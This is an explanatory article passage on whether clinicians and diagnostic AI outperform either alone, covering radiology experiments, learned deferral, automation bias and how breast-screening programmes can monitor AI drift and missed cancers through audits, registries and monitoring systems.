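A clinician and an AI achieve complementarity on a task if their joint answers are more accurate than either's alone. Most studies use a weaker test, comparing clinicians who have AI with clinicians who don't. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a clinician 70%, and the clinician with the AI 80%, the AI has improved the clinician's accuracy but would have been more accurate alone.

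Suppose the AI and the clinician each give a yes-or-no answer for the same ten patients. Both are right about patients 1 to 5, only the AI is right about 6 to 8, and only the clinician about 9 and 10. The table shows the number of correct answers.

| Patients | AI alone | Clinician alone | Together, if she tosses a coin when they disagree | Together, if she always picks the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
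| 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 to 8 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 on average | 3 |
| 9 and 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 on average | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 7.5 on average | 10 |

The clinician and the AI make different mistakes, so together they could get all ten cases right. But if the clinician can't tell which answer is right when they disagree, the pair does slightly worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, she has to settle at least four of the five disagreements correctly.

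If the clinician and the AI make mostly the same mistakes, her judgment about whose answer to accept hardly matters. Suppose the AI is still wrong about patients 9 and 10, and the clinician is wrong about patients 8, 9 and 10. They disagree only about patient 8, so choosing between their answers can't get more than eight patients right, which the AI already does alone. Tasks with more than two possible answers leave a little more room for improvement, since a clinician and an AI may arrive at a diagnosis that neither proposed at first, according to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026).

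### Radiologists with an AI better than most of them

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's probability for each finding, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, used only the image. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers, so "accuracy" here means agreement with experts.

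The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined its score with a radiologist's own estimate would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so the radiologists had information that the AI lacked. Yet showing them the AI's probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

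The AI had little effect on average because its gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with it when it gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when the probability was intermediate. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise an estimate:

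log-odds with AI = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × evidence in the AI's score

The odds are the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease. Someone who combined the two perfectly would give each a weight of 1, so the radiologists gave the AI roughly a quarter of the weight they should have. They also mistakenly treated the AI's score as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image they had looked at.

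An invented example shows how that misleads a radiologist. A finding occurs in 10% of patients. She sees a faint shadow and estimates a 40% chance that the patient has the finding, and then the AI estimates 30%. Because 30% is above the 10% base rate, the fitted formula treats it as evidence of disease and raises her estimate to about 50%. But her estimate already accounts for the shadow. Among patients with a shadow like this one, 30% may be an unusually low score, in which case she should have lowered her estimate.

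This result complicates the usual account of automation bias. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight on average, but it still misled them in particular cases. In the model, underweighting alone would waste some of the AI's help but do no harm. The harm comes from double counting, which a radiologist can't avoid just by being more sceptical or more trusting.

#### Who gains from the AI

It would be hard for hospitals to give AI only to the radiologists who benefit from it, because they are difficult to identify in advance. About 48% of the radiologists in the experiment improved on the main findings. In 2024 Yu and colleagues analysed 140 of the radiologists and found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted the benefit. The AI's own accuracy mattered more. When its probability was within 20 percentage points of the experts', radiologists' estimates improved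 by 0.7 points on average. In the rare cases where it was off by more than 80 points, their estimates got worse by about 17 points.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data for all 227 radiologists to examine calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's confidence matches her accuracy. Someone who is 95% confident on average and right 90% of the time has a gap of five percentage points. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with smaller gaps gained more from the AI. One possible explanation is that a radiologist has to know when to trust herself before she can know when to trust the software. The evidence is rather weak, however, because the association falls just short of statistical significance when every radiologist counts equally (p = 0.054), and nobody has shown that improving a radiologist's calibration would increase the benefit.

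Martin also reports a small average gain, with accuracy rising from 90.09% to 90.61% across 15 findings, or about one extra correct answer in every 200. Agarwal and colleagues concentrated on two broad findings and measured how far each probability was from the reference. Martin's result is compatible with their conclusion that radiologists lost most of the AI's potential benefit.

### The same pattern outside radiology

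*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did much better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but somewhat worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

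The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people sorted images of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

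If they are right, the accuracy argument for letting a clinician make the final decision weakens as the software improves. This is probably the best support for the view of Emanuel and his co-authors that doctors will start to make AI's results worse. The evidence is limited, though, because many of the participants were students or paid online workers, and the experiments predate today's systems. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combinations. Every experiment measures accuracy with some error, so the higher of two scores, which serves as the baseline, is partly luck.

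#### Newer results in medicine

*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), a study with 11 radiologists, compared having the radiologist decide with the AI's help to having the AI decide with the radiologist's help. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on positive cases and accuracy on negative cases.

| Who decides | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.698 |
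| Radiologist with the AI's support | 0.743 |
| AI alone | 0.824 |
| AI with the radiologist's support | 0.841 |

The second row is the usual arrangement, and it loses most of the AI's advantage. The last row may show complementarity, but its lead over the AI alone is well within the margin of error. A computer combined the human and AI assessments, as it did in the formula that beat 86% of radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues warn that radiologists who know a computer will adjust their estimates may start reporting them strategically, for instance by exaggerating a suspicion to make sure it counts.

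Experiments also end before participants have had much time to learn. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The share of AI-flagged clots that the radiologists rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

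Those figures could equally mean that radiologists learned when the AI is right or that they stopped challenging it. Mortality is not sensitive enough to separate the two explanations, since most patients scanned for a clot would survive an occasional reading error. The follow-up scans don't settle the question either. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot but the AI had found none, and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, radiologist and AI agreed on no clot in 54% of the later scans. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved some of the clots.

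Breast screening offers the most promising evidence that clinicians and AI can do better together than either can alone. In ScreenTrustCAD, where the radiologists did not see the AI's result, one radiologist plus AI found more cancers than two radiologists or AI alone. MASAI had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's performance.

### Separate roles for AI and radiologists

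In an editorial in the journal Radiology, Rajpurkar and Topol concluded from results like these that hospitals should give radiologists and AI separate parts of the work. They reasoned that if radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, hospitals should stop asking them to decide this for every image. RSNA's summary of the editorial describes three arrangements.

In the AI-first arrangement, the software starts the job, for example by assembling the patient's history from the electronic record, and the radiologist then interprets the image. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports this, because the history was the only addition that improved their radiologists' accuracy. But a summary can leave out the important fact, and the radiologist would have to open the full record to notice. In one of the editorial's examples, according to RSNA, a trauma centre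 might have AI review chest X-rays first overnight. The AI would then be reading the image, not just preparing the context, and a radiologist who saw its result before doing her own reading would be in the situation that separating the tasks was supposed to avoid.

In the doctor-first arrangement, the radiologist interprets the image, and the AI writes up the report and recommends follow-up. Her reading stays independent of the AI, so a false or missing mark can't influence it. But if the AI never examines the image, it can't find a tumour she overlooked. A hospital that chose this arrangement for screening would give up the extra cancers detected through PRAIM's safety net. It would also save only the time spent on typing and dictation.

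The third arrangement, case allocation, divides patients between the AI, the radiologist, and both together. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best allocation for airspace opacity, a cloudy patch on the lung that can be fluid, pus or blood. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and treated a false alarm as half as costly as a miss. If a miss costs less than about $100, the best allocation has the AI decide nearly all cases. If a miss costs so much that accuracy matters far more than the price of a reading, a radiologist takes part in 51% of cases, in most of them without seeing the AI's result. They conclude that radiologists should work separately from the AI rather than with its help.

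This is the strongest quantitative argument for separate roles, but it covers one finding at a time, and a real chest X-ray has to be checked for many. If the AI's confidence is high for the lungs but low for the heart, a radiologist has to open the image anyway, and most of the saving disappears. A radiologist who knows she gets only the cases where the AI's confidence was low may also read them differently from the mixed cases in the experiment. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

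*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from Northwestern University, objects to the whole direction. It argues that medicine needs AI teammates and that the handovers matter more than the quality of the parts. It cites a Stanford experiment in which a diagnostic system built from the best AI program for each step reached 67.7% accuracy, while one built from weaker programs that worked together better reached 77.4%. No clinicians took part in that comparison, so it is weak evidence of how well a radiologist would take over from software, but it is a fair warning against judging each role separately. The commentary also accepts that AI can report normal chest X-rays alone, so its position is closer to case allocation than its title suggests.

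Rajpurkar and Topol want pilots that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes, and they don't claim to have proved that separation works. In the meta-analysis, only three of the 106 experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their average result was slightly positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect of dividing the work could be substantially positive or negative.

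### Learned deferral

Case allocation needs a rule for who gets which patient. Developers can write one by hand, as when a hospital releases every X-ray that scores below 20. In learned deferral, they derive the rule from past cases:

1. They collect cases for which they have the AI's score, a clinician's independent decision and a reliable final diagnosis.
2. For each range of scores, they compare how often the AI and the clinician were right.
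3. They let the AI decide in the ranges where it did better, or nearly as well if they also count the clinician's time, and defer the rest to a clinician.
4. They test the rule on cases that played no part in setting it.
5. In use, the AI scores each new patient, and the rule either issues the AI's answer or passes the patient to a clinician.

With invented figures, the result could look like this:

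| AI score | Share of patients | AI right | Clinician right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 60% | 99% | 98% | AI |
| 21 to 70 | 30% | 70% | 85% | Clinician |
| 71 to 100 | 10% | 95% | 93% | AI |
| All patients | 100% | 89.9% | 93.6% | Together: 94.4% |

The AI is clearly worse than the clinician overall, but the two together do better than either alone, and the clinician reads only 30% of the cases. She also never has to judge the AI's advice. In practice, the developers would have to count misses and false alarms separately, because an error in the first row means that someone who is ill is sent home.

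In a retrospective study of German screening data, published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2022, Christian Leibig and colleagues tested dividing mammograms between an AI and radiologists. The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. But when it decided only the examinations it was confident about and radiologists' recorded decisions stood for the rest, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher and specificity 1.0 point higher than with radiologists alone. CoDoC, a system that Google researchers and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2023, learns when to rely on the AI from both the AI's confidence and how well clinicians did at each confidence score. It needs no access to the AI's inner workings. On old British mammograms, it reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers.

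Prospective studies have tested only parts of this approach. PRAIM used software from Leibig's company that sorts examinations in a similar way, but radiologists still read every image. There still seems to be no trial in which a learned rule decides which patients a clinician sees.

#### A disagreement over the same data

The newest retrospective test complicates the case for separating the AI's work from the radiologist's. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used the X-rays and readings from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. They trained one rule to choose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, and a second that could also choose a radiologist who sees the AI's result.

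| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologist with AI | 92.3% |
| Deferral with two options | 92.0% |
| Deferral with three options | 97.5% |

Ordinary deferral produced no benefit here, and almost all of the benefit came from the third option, which Agarwal and colleagues think hospitals should seldom use. Their analysis differs from that of Sun and colleagues, who covered 14 findings, pooled the radiologists' answers into one composite reader and did not count the cost of anyone's time. Pooling cancels out some individual mistakes, so the composite reader may use advice more sensibly than a real radiologist would.

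The size of the jump is also a reason for caution. The best rule reached 97.5% even when its only input was which finding was in question, so it could make the same choice for every patient. Radiologists with AI were on average barely better than the AI. For the third option to add more than five points, either they were far better than the AI on some findings and far worse on others, or the two-option rule failed to learn a pattern that was there. Sun and colleagues suspect the latter, since they had only 324 images. On two larger datasets, the two-option rule did beat the AI and the radiologist, and the three-option rule did better still, but the researchers had simulated both the AI's answers and its effect on radiologists.

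If Agarwal and colleagues are right, a hospital's software should hide its score from the radiologist when it defers a case, but if Sun and colleagues are right, it should show the score for selected findings. A prospective study could randomise deferred cases to either approach.

### Reducing over-reliance when both read the case

Under any of these arrangements, clinicians and AI will share some cases, and designers have several ways to make clinicians less likely to follow a wrong answer from the AI.

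The most direct change is to have the clinician record her own reading before she sees the AI's. The AI then can't affect where she looks first, and the hospital has a record of what she would have decided without it. But she still has to do a full unaided reading, so the AI saves her little time. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies that used this order, including one in which 21 professionals at an Italian hospital classified heart rhythms. Since all seven used it, they can't show that it works better than another order. Recording a first reading also doesn't prevent double counting. A radiologist who has written down a first estimate of 40% still doesn't know how much of the AI's 30% comes from the shadow she has already seen. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then again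 with it. Pooled results from this group and one other show that the AI still worsened the readings of radiologists who had been confident that a finding was absent.

A milder version is for the software to delay showing its result, for example by 30 seconds. This gives the clinician time to form a view without requiring her to enter it, though she may just wait for the result. MASAI did something similar with the AI's marks, but not with its score. There is little direct evidence on delays in clinical work.

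If the AI alerts the clinician only when it disagrees with her, as PRAIM's safety net did for highly suspicious examinations, she reaches her own conclusion first and isn't interrupted when they agree. But she may come to rely on the warning, and the software can't warn her about a cancer it has also missed. An alert that appears only after a "normal" reading also doesn't reduce false alarms.

Showing the AI's confidence in each case should help clinicians know when to defer, the second condition for complementarity, but the evidence so far is disappointing. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, performance was no better in experiments that displayed the AI's confidence than in those that didn't, and the same was true of explanations. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists saw a probability for every finding and did worst when the AI was uncertain. That suggests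 withholding uncertain results, although radiologists could then infer from a missing result that the AI was unsure.

#### The nudge trial

A 2026 randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had better results with a different kind of confidence signal. Like the trial by Qazi and colleagues, it gave AI-trained physicians (72 in this trial) six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations, and the others also saw two cues. The first showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their expectations. The second was a rating of the recommendation for the current case, averaged across three language models from different families and shown as a number and a coloured traffic light.

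Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). If the cues made no difference on the three cases without errors, the gain on the other three would be about 15 points. That is a large effect for something that takes a few seconds to read, but the interval includes gains too small to matter.

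Because the same physicians saw both cues, the trial can't separate the cues' effects. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the combined effect, since a general accuracy figure is the same for a good recommendation and a bad one. If so, the trial is mainly evidence that a second opinion on the AI's answer helps, and the effect depends on how good that opinion is. The planted errors may have been easier for the three models to detect than the mistakes ChatGPT makes by itself. Where language models tend to make the same mistake, all three could approve the same wrong diagnosis, and the physician would see a green light beside it.

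Half of the recommendations were also wrong. If errors were rarer, most red lights could be false alarms, and physicians might learn to ignore them. For example, if only 2 of 100 recommendations were wrong, and the signal turned red for both but also for 10 of the 98 correct ones, 10 of the 12 red lights would be false alarms.

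## Whether failures in unread cases can be noticed

When radiologists read every image, each disagreement between a radiologist and the AI leaves a record that the hospital can count. If nobody reads the examinations that the AI classifies as normal, the hospital has no such record. Nash and colleagues make this point about chest X-rays, where departments usually check quality with discrepancy audits. They also doubt that error reports from staff could make up for the missing records, because hospitals report few problems with medical devices of any kind.

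Supervisors can stop a failing system only if they learn that it is failing. The case for supervising the system instead of checking each patient's result therefore depends on how soon they find out.

### How a missed cancer comes to light

If the AI labels a mammogram with a small cancer as normal, the programme learns of the mistake only when the woman develops symptoms or has her next screen, which is two years later in Norway and three in the UK. The programme may never find out if she moves away.

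A late diagnosis also doesn't prove that the AI made a mistake. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers and judged that 8 of the cancers had been missed, 19 had left no sign on the images, and the rest had left only minimal signs. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that 82 of 119 interval cancers in the Swiss programme described earlier showed nothing abnormal on a second look.

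Cancers that only the AI missed would therefore be hard to pick out. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran Vara's software on old Norwegian mammograms that two radiologists had already read. The 70% of examinations with the lowest scores included 107 cancers that the radiologists had found at screening and 625 interval cancers, which they had not found. If no one had read that 70%, there would have been about six interval cancers for every cancer that only the AI missed. Doubling the AI's own misses would have raised the total from 732 to 839, about 15%.

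The software may also change before the results arrive. Eisemann and colleagues report three updates to the AI models during PRAIM's 20 months, while interval cancers take two to three years to count. A programme could learn how many cancers a version missed only after replacing it. Early figures may not be a good substitute for that count, because an update can improve some results and not others. AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening* describes an update that gave the highest score to more of the cancers found at screening but made no difference for interval cancers.

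### Google's AI in NHS breast screening

A British study shows how quickly an AI's results can change when it moves from old images to new ones. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's mammography AI on past examinations of 115,973 women at five NHS screening services, most of them screened in 2015 or 2016. They counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, long enough to include the next screen. Of the 2,001 cancers, radiologists had found 876 at the original screen, 336 were diagnosed between screens (interval cancers), and 789 were found at the next screen.

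| | AI | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Women flagged for recall | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |

Both sensitivities look low because many cancers found three years later would have been tiny or absent at the first screen. The AI's sensitivity was 91.3% for cancers found at that screen. It also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, but marked the exact lesion in only 58.1% of those. Some of the other women it flagged might have had further tests on the wrong spot and been told again that they had no cancer.

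The AI did particularly well with women who had no earlier mammograms. It would have recalled 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and found at least as many cancers.

#### Replacing the second reader in a simulation

Kelly and colleagues then simulated replacing the second human reader with the AI. The number of human readings before arbitration fell by 46.4%, but arbitration readings rose by 60.3%, because the AI and the remaining reader disagreed more often than two humans had. An arbitration takes about as long as five ordinary readings, so readers' total time fell by 32.1%.

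Cancer detection rose by 17.7% at services that arbitrate every proposed recall and by 20.2% at those that arbitrate only disagreements. The AI and one reader found 231 cancers that two readers missed, and missed 40 that two readers found. These figures describe what the readers and the AI would have passed on to arbitration or a clinic. They don't account for arbitrators dismissing some of the AI's correct findings, as happened in other studies.

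#### The silent deployment

The second phase was a silent trial at 12 screening sites run by two London services, between November 2023 and February 2024. The AI analysed mammograms from 9,266 women, typically within 18 minutes of the examination, and had no effect on their care. Kelly and colleagues had set a separate operating point for each service using older images. After about two weeks they compared the AI's recall rate with the first reader's, because they could not yet know which women had a missed cancer.

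| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI recall rate, initial operating point | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader's recall rate, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI recall rate, adjusted operating point | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader's recall rate, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the AI's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's. The adjustment achieved this at service 1, but at service 2 the AI's rate was still more than five points above the reader's.

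The AI could still tell cancer from healthy tissue as well as before. In both phases, a breast with a cancer found at screening would score higher than a breast without one about 98% of the time. But scores had risen overall, so the old threshold flagged too many healthy women. This is a form of drift, which Kelly and colleagues attribute to several changes over eight years, including newer machines, a different mix of women, and human readers who had become less likely to recall women.

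In the retrospective data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the newer Hologic Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on the older Lorad Selenia, which suggests that the machines in particular affected its recall rate.

A software update on the same machine can have an even larger effect. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* examined screening in the Aberdeen area from 2016 to 2019 with a different AI product, Mia. Mia would have recalled 8% to 13% of women each month before the update and 24% to 39% after it. The AI software stayed the same, and the first human reader's recall rate hardly changed. The researchers found the cause by checking the machine's software version, which was recorded in the image files, and then set a separate threshold for each version.

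To guard against a repeat, the Aberdeen centre in the later GEMINI study paused all hardware and software changes to its mammography machines while the study ran (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*), which a programme that uses AI for years can't do. Mia's vendor also recommended recalibrating the AI first, but the centre lacked the time and the approvals. An old coding error in the hospital's computer system kept the images of 29.1% of women from reaching the AI. Radiologists' recall and cancer detection rates were almost the same for these women as for the others, so only a count of processed images would have revealed the fault.

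### Signals that arrive at once and signals that take years

Supervisors can see some of these changes on the day they happen, but they have to wait for direct evidence of missed cancers.

| Signal | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Machine model, software version and number of images processed | Same day | Whether accuracy has changed |
| AI scores and the share called normal | Days to weeks | Errors that leave the overall pattern of scores unchanged |
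| Recall rate and disagreements with human readers | Days to weeks | Errors in examinations that nobody reads |
| Cancers found after recall | Weeks to months | Small losses in detection |
| Interval cancers | Up to two or three years | Whether the cancer was visible, until someone reviews the images |
| Cancers found at the next screen | Two or three years, sometimes longer | Women who don't return |

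The early signals are valuable because a threshold that no longer fits can do a lot of damage. In London and Aberdeen the scores rose, which would have sent more examinations to radiologists and wasted their time. If scores fell instead, the AI would release more examinations, including more with cancer. The Norwegian data of Hovda and colleagues show how quickly the number of cancers grows:

| Lowest-scoring examinations released | Cancers among them that radiologists had found | Per 100,000 released |
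|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 4 |
| 70% | 107 | 15 |
| 80% | 200 | 25 |
| 90% | 423 | 46 |

If a shift in scores raised the share of cases released from 50% to 70%, the AI would miss five times as many of these cancers. Chance alone usually moves the weekly share by less than five points at a site that screens 470 women a week, about the size of a typical site in PRAIM. Staff there would therefore notice the jump within a week or two, whereas waiting for the missed cancers to appear would take years.

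The early signals are much less useful when an AI gives low scores to the expected number of women but more of those women have cancer. Suppose new image processing blurs the fine calcifications that are the only sign of some cancers. The AI would start to miss those cancers, but they are so rare that the overall distribution of scores would hardly change.

Researchers rely on indirect signals partly because direct ones are expensive. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) argues that checking accuracy continuously requires clinicians to label cases promptly, which is expensive and can cancel out the time that AI saves, so it proposes tracking the images and the AI's outputs instead. An earlier version of its drift measure followed accuracy closely in tests with artificial drift, but researchers could test only the kinds of drift they had thought of.

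### ATMON, Vara's monitoring system

Vara says its software could be certified to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist only because of a monitoring system called ATMON. By the company's account, ATMON sets and monitors each site's operating point and tracks mammography hardware, system health, daily performance signals, the recall rate and the cancer detection rate. If these signals move outside defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

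This is a sensible design for the problems seen in London and Aberdeen. It would quickly detect a change of machine or a sudden rise in recalls, and the response to an alarm is safe and takes little radiologist time. A typical PRAIM site would have about 265 unread normals a week. If two radiologists each read all of them at PRAIM's mean of 39 seconds per reading, the combined work would take about six hours, so the site could set limits strict enough to produce some false alarms. The site would also need to go back and read the examinations released since the fault began, a step missing from Vara's description.

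ATMON has the same weakness as any system that relies on early signals. The cancer detection rate covers only the women whose images someone reads. A typical PRAIM site finds about 150 cancers a year, and that number commonly varies by a dozen through chance. If the AI began to miss two or three more cancers a year, the change would be too small to distinguish from chance variation. ATMON could reveal a collapse in detection, but probably not a modest decline.

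The evidence that ATMON works also comes from the vendor. Vara says it has tracked every clinical case since 2019, but its announcements don't give the limits or the number of times ATMON has returned a site to full reading. Vara also reports no test in which outsiders introduced a fault to see whether ATMON caught it. It compares its AI to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilots in critical situations, but there is no equivalent of the instruments that show within seconds that a plane is losing height to show that a woman who got an all-clear has cancer.

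### What one site could learn from its own missed cancers

PRAIM's figures allow a rough estimate of how many cancers would be among the examinations a site left unread. Radiologists still read the 262,055 examinations that the AI had tagged normal, and found 45 cancers among them. The median site screened 40,101 women in about 20 months, or roughly 24,300 a year. The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations normal, so a site that stopped reading those would leave about 13,800 unread each year.

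Expected cancers = 13,800 × 45 ÷ 262,055 ≈ 2.4 a year

The actual number would vary by chance. The table uses the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, unconnected events.

| Cancers among a year's unread normals | Probability at the usual rate (2.4 expected) | Probability if the rate doubles (4.7 expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 58% | 15% |
| 3 or 4 | 33% | 34% |
| 5 or more | 9% | 51% |

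If the site set an alarm at five cancers, it would get a false alarm in about 9% of years and detect a doubling in only about half of the years when one occurred. An alarm at four would detect a doubling about 70% of the time but would give a false alarm in more than 20% of years.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the site knows about every cancer a radiologist would have found. If nobody reads the examinations, these cancers surface later, among the much larger number that radiologists would also have missed. At the Norwegian rates, the same site would expect about 14 cancers to emerge from each year's unread normals, and a radiologist would have found only two of them. An alarm set at 20 cancers would have a similar false-alarm rate, about 8%, but if the AI's own misses doubled from two to four, it would detect the change only about a fifth of the time, and two or three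 years late.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Random human audit

Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI labels normal. Auditing one mammogram in ten would add 1,380 readings a year at the typical PRAIM site. This would take a radiologist about 26 hours at 67 seconds per reading, the mean in PRAIM for examinations without a normal tag.

The audit would find a cancer about once every four years, so it could not measure the miss rate at a single site. It could find more common faults, such as poor images or examinations that the software should have rejected. If 1% of the unread normal examinations had such a fault, the audit would find about 14 a year.

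Random audits work better for chest X-rays. In the NHS silent trial described earlier, experts identified 31 significant misses among 12,422 X-rays that the AI called normal. A 10% audit would have found about three of them in a year, soon enough to help those patients if radiologists read the sample within days. The auditors shouldn't know which images the AI called normal, or they may read them less carefully.

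A hospital can also concentrate the audit on the unread examinations with the highest scores. In Norway, 86 of the 107 cancers in the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations were in the top two-sevenths of that group. If the typical PRAIM site had the same pattern, it could find nearly three times as many cancers with the same number of readings. It would still find less than one a year, and it would have to correct for the uneven sampling before estimating a miss rate.

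#### Pooling results across sites

If radiologists audited every unread normal at 12 sites of this size for a year, they would expect to find about 28 cancers. An alarm set at 37 cancers would go off falsely in about 7% of years and would catch a doubling across all the sites more than 99% of the time. Pooling the sites' results therefore helps most with faults that affect every site, such as a bad software update. If the miss rate doubled at only one site, the expected total would rise from 28 to about 31, which the alarm would usually miss. Programmes would do better to group the results by machine model and software version as well as by site.

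Hospitals can share results without sharing patients' images. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested at two NHS trusts, that analyses images locally and sends only summary figures to a central dashboard. The system looked for unusual images and for changes in how often the AI reported each finding and how often human readers accepted its results. Most of the unusual images had quality problems, and the AI's outputs were largely stable. Agreement with the AI rose over time at one trust, which may have been a sign of automation bias.

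The test used old chest X-rays and two commercial AI products. It did not measure either product's accuracy, so it shows that the monitoring can run but not that it catches dangerous errors. Several of the researchers work for the platform's maker, Newton's Tree. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second trust's data too late, so they could report two of the three kinds of monitoring at only one trust. The third kind, agreement with readers, could not be measured for X-rays that nobody reads.

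#### Linking to cancer registries

A national cancer registry can match later diagnoses to the original mammograms, even for women treated at another hospital. This matching is the only remedy discussed here that counts the cancers both the AI and radiologists would miss, and it requires no extra reading of healthy women's images. Radiologists still have to review the images of women with interval cancers to judge which cancers were visible, and these reviews can fall behind. In the first Aberdeen study, radiologists had not yet classified 57 of the 138 interval cancers because of delays during the pandemic.

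The records also have to be complete. Kelly and colleagues found that local services' databases can lack interval cancers, and they had to add known cases to match the national figures. A site that relied on its local database could mistake missing records for good performance.

Checking the AI in separate groups of women takes even more data. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a programme needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group, such as an ethnic minority, to tell whether the AI's sensitivity in that group is within five percentage points of a human reader's. Their two London services found 73 such cancers among all the women in the silent trial.

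#### A second AI

A second AI could check every examination that the first one classifies as normal and send the suspicious ones to a radiologist. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes such a system for brain scans. It runs several independently trained models alongside a commercial product that detects bleeding in the brain, and uses their level of agreement to measure confidence in each result. A change in that level over time may also indicate drift. The system works without human labels or access to the commercial product's inner workings.

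Using a second AI to choose which unread cases radiologists check could use their time far better than random audit. Suppose, with invented figures, that the second AI flagged 2% of the typical site's unread normals and that these included half of the missed cancers. Radiologists would read 276 flagged examinations a year and find about one cancer. If they read 276 randomly chosen examinations a year instead, they would find one about every 20 years.

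The benefit of a second AI depends on it making different mistakes from the first, and a machine update may affect both at once. A hospital would still need some human auditing of the second AI and would have to pay for and maintain two products.

#### Staged release

A programme can also begin with a silent trial, then let the AI release only the lowest-scoring examinations, and later raise the share it releases. Kelly and colleagues recommend introducing AI in phases so that each site can adjust the threshold to its own machines and patients. Two weeks of silent running revealed the problem in London before it could affect anyone.

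Staged release limits how many women a hidden fault can harm, but it saves radiologists less time in the early stages. The safest first stage also provides the least evidence about missed cancers. If a site that screens 24,300 women a year released the lowest-scoring half, the Norwegian rate suggests that over two years the AI would miss about one cancer that radiologists would have found. At that rate, the site would have about a 37% chance of recording no misses in those two years, and the chance would still be about 14% if the true rate were twice as high. A programme that moved to the next stage because it had recorded no misses would be relying mainly on recall rates, scores and equipment checks.

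## Who is responsible and what the law allows

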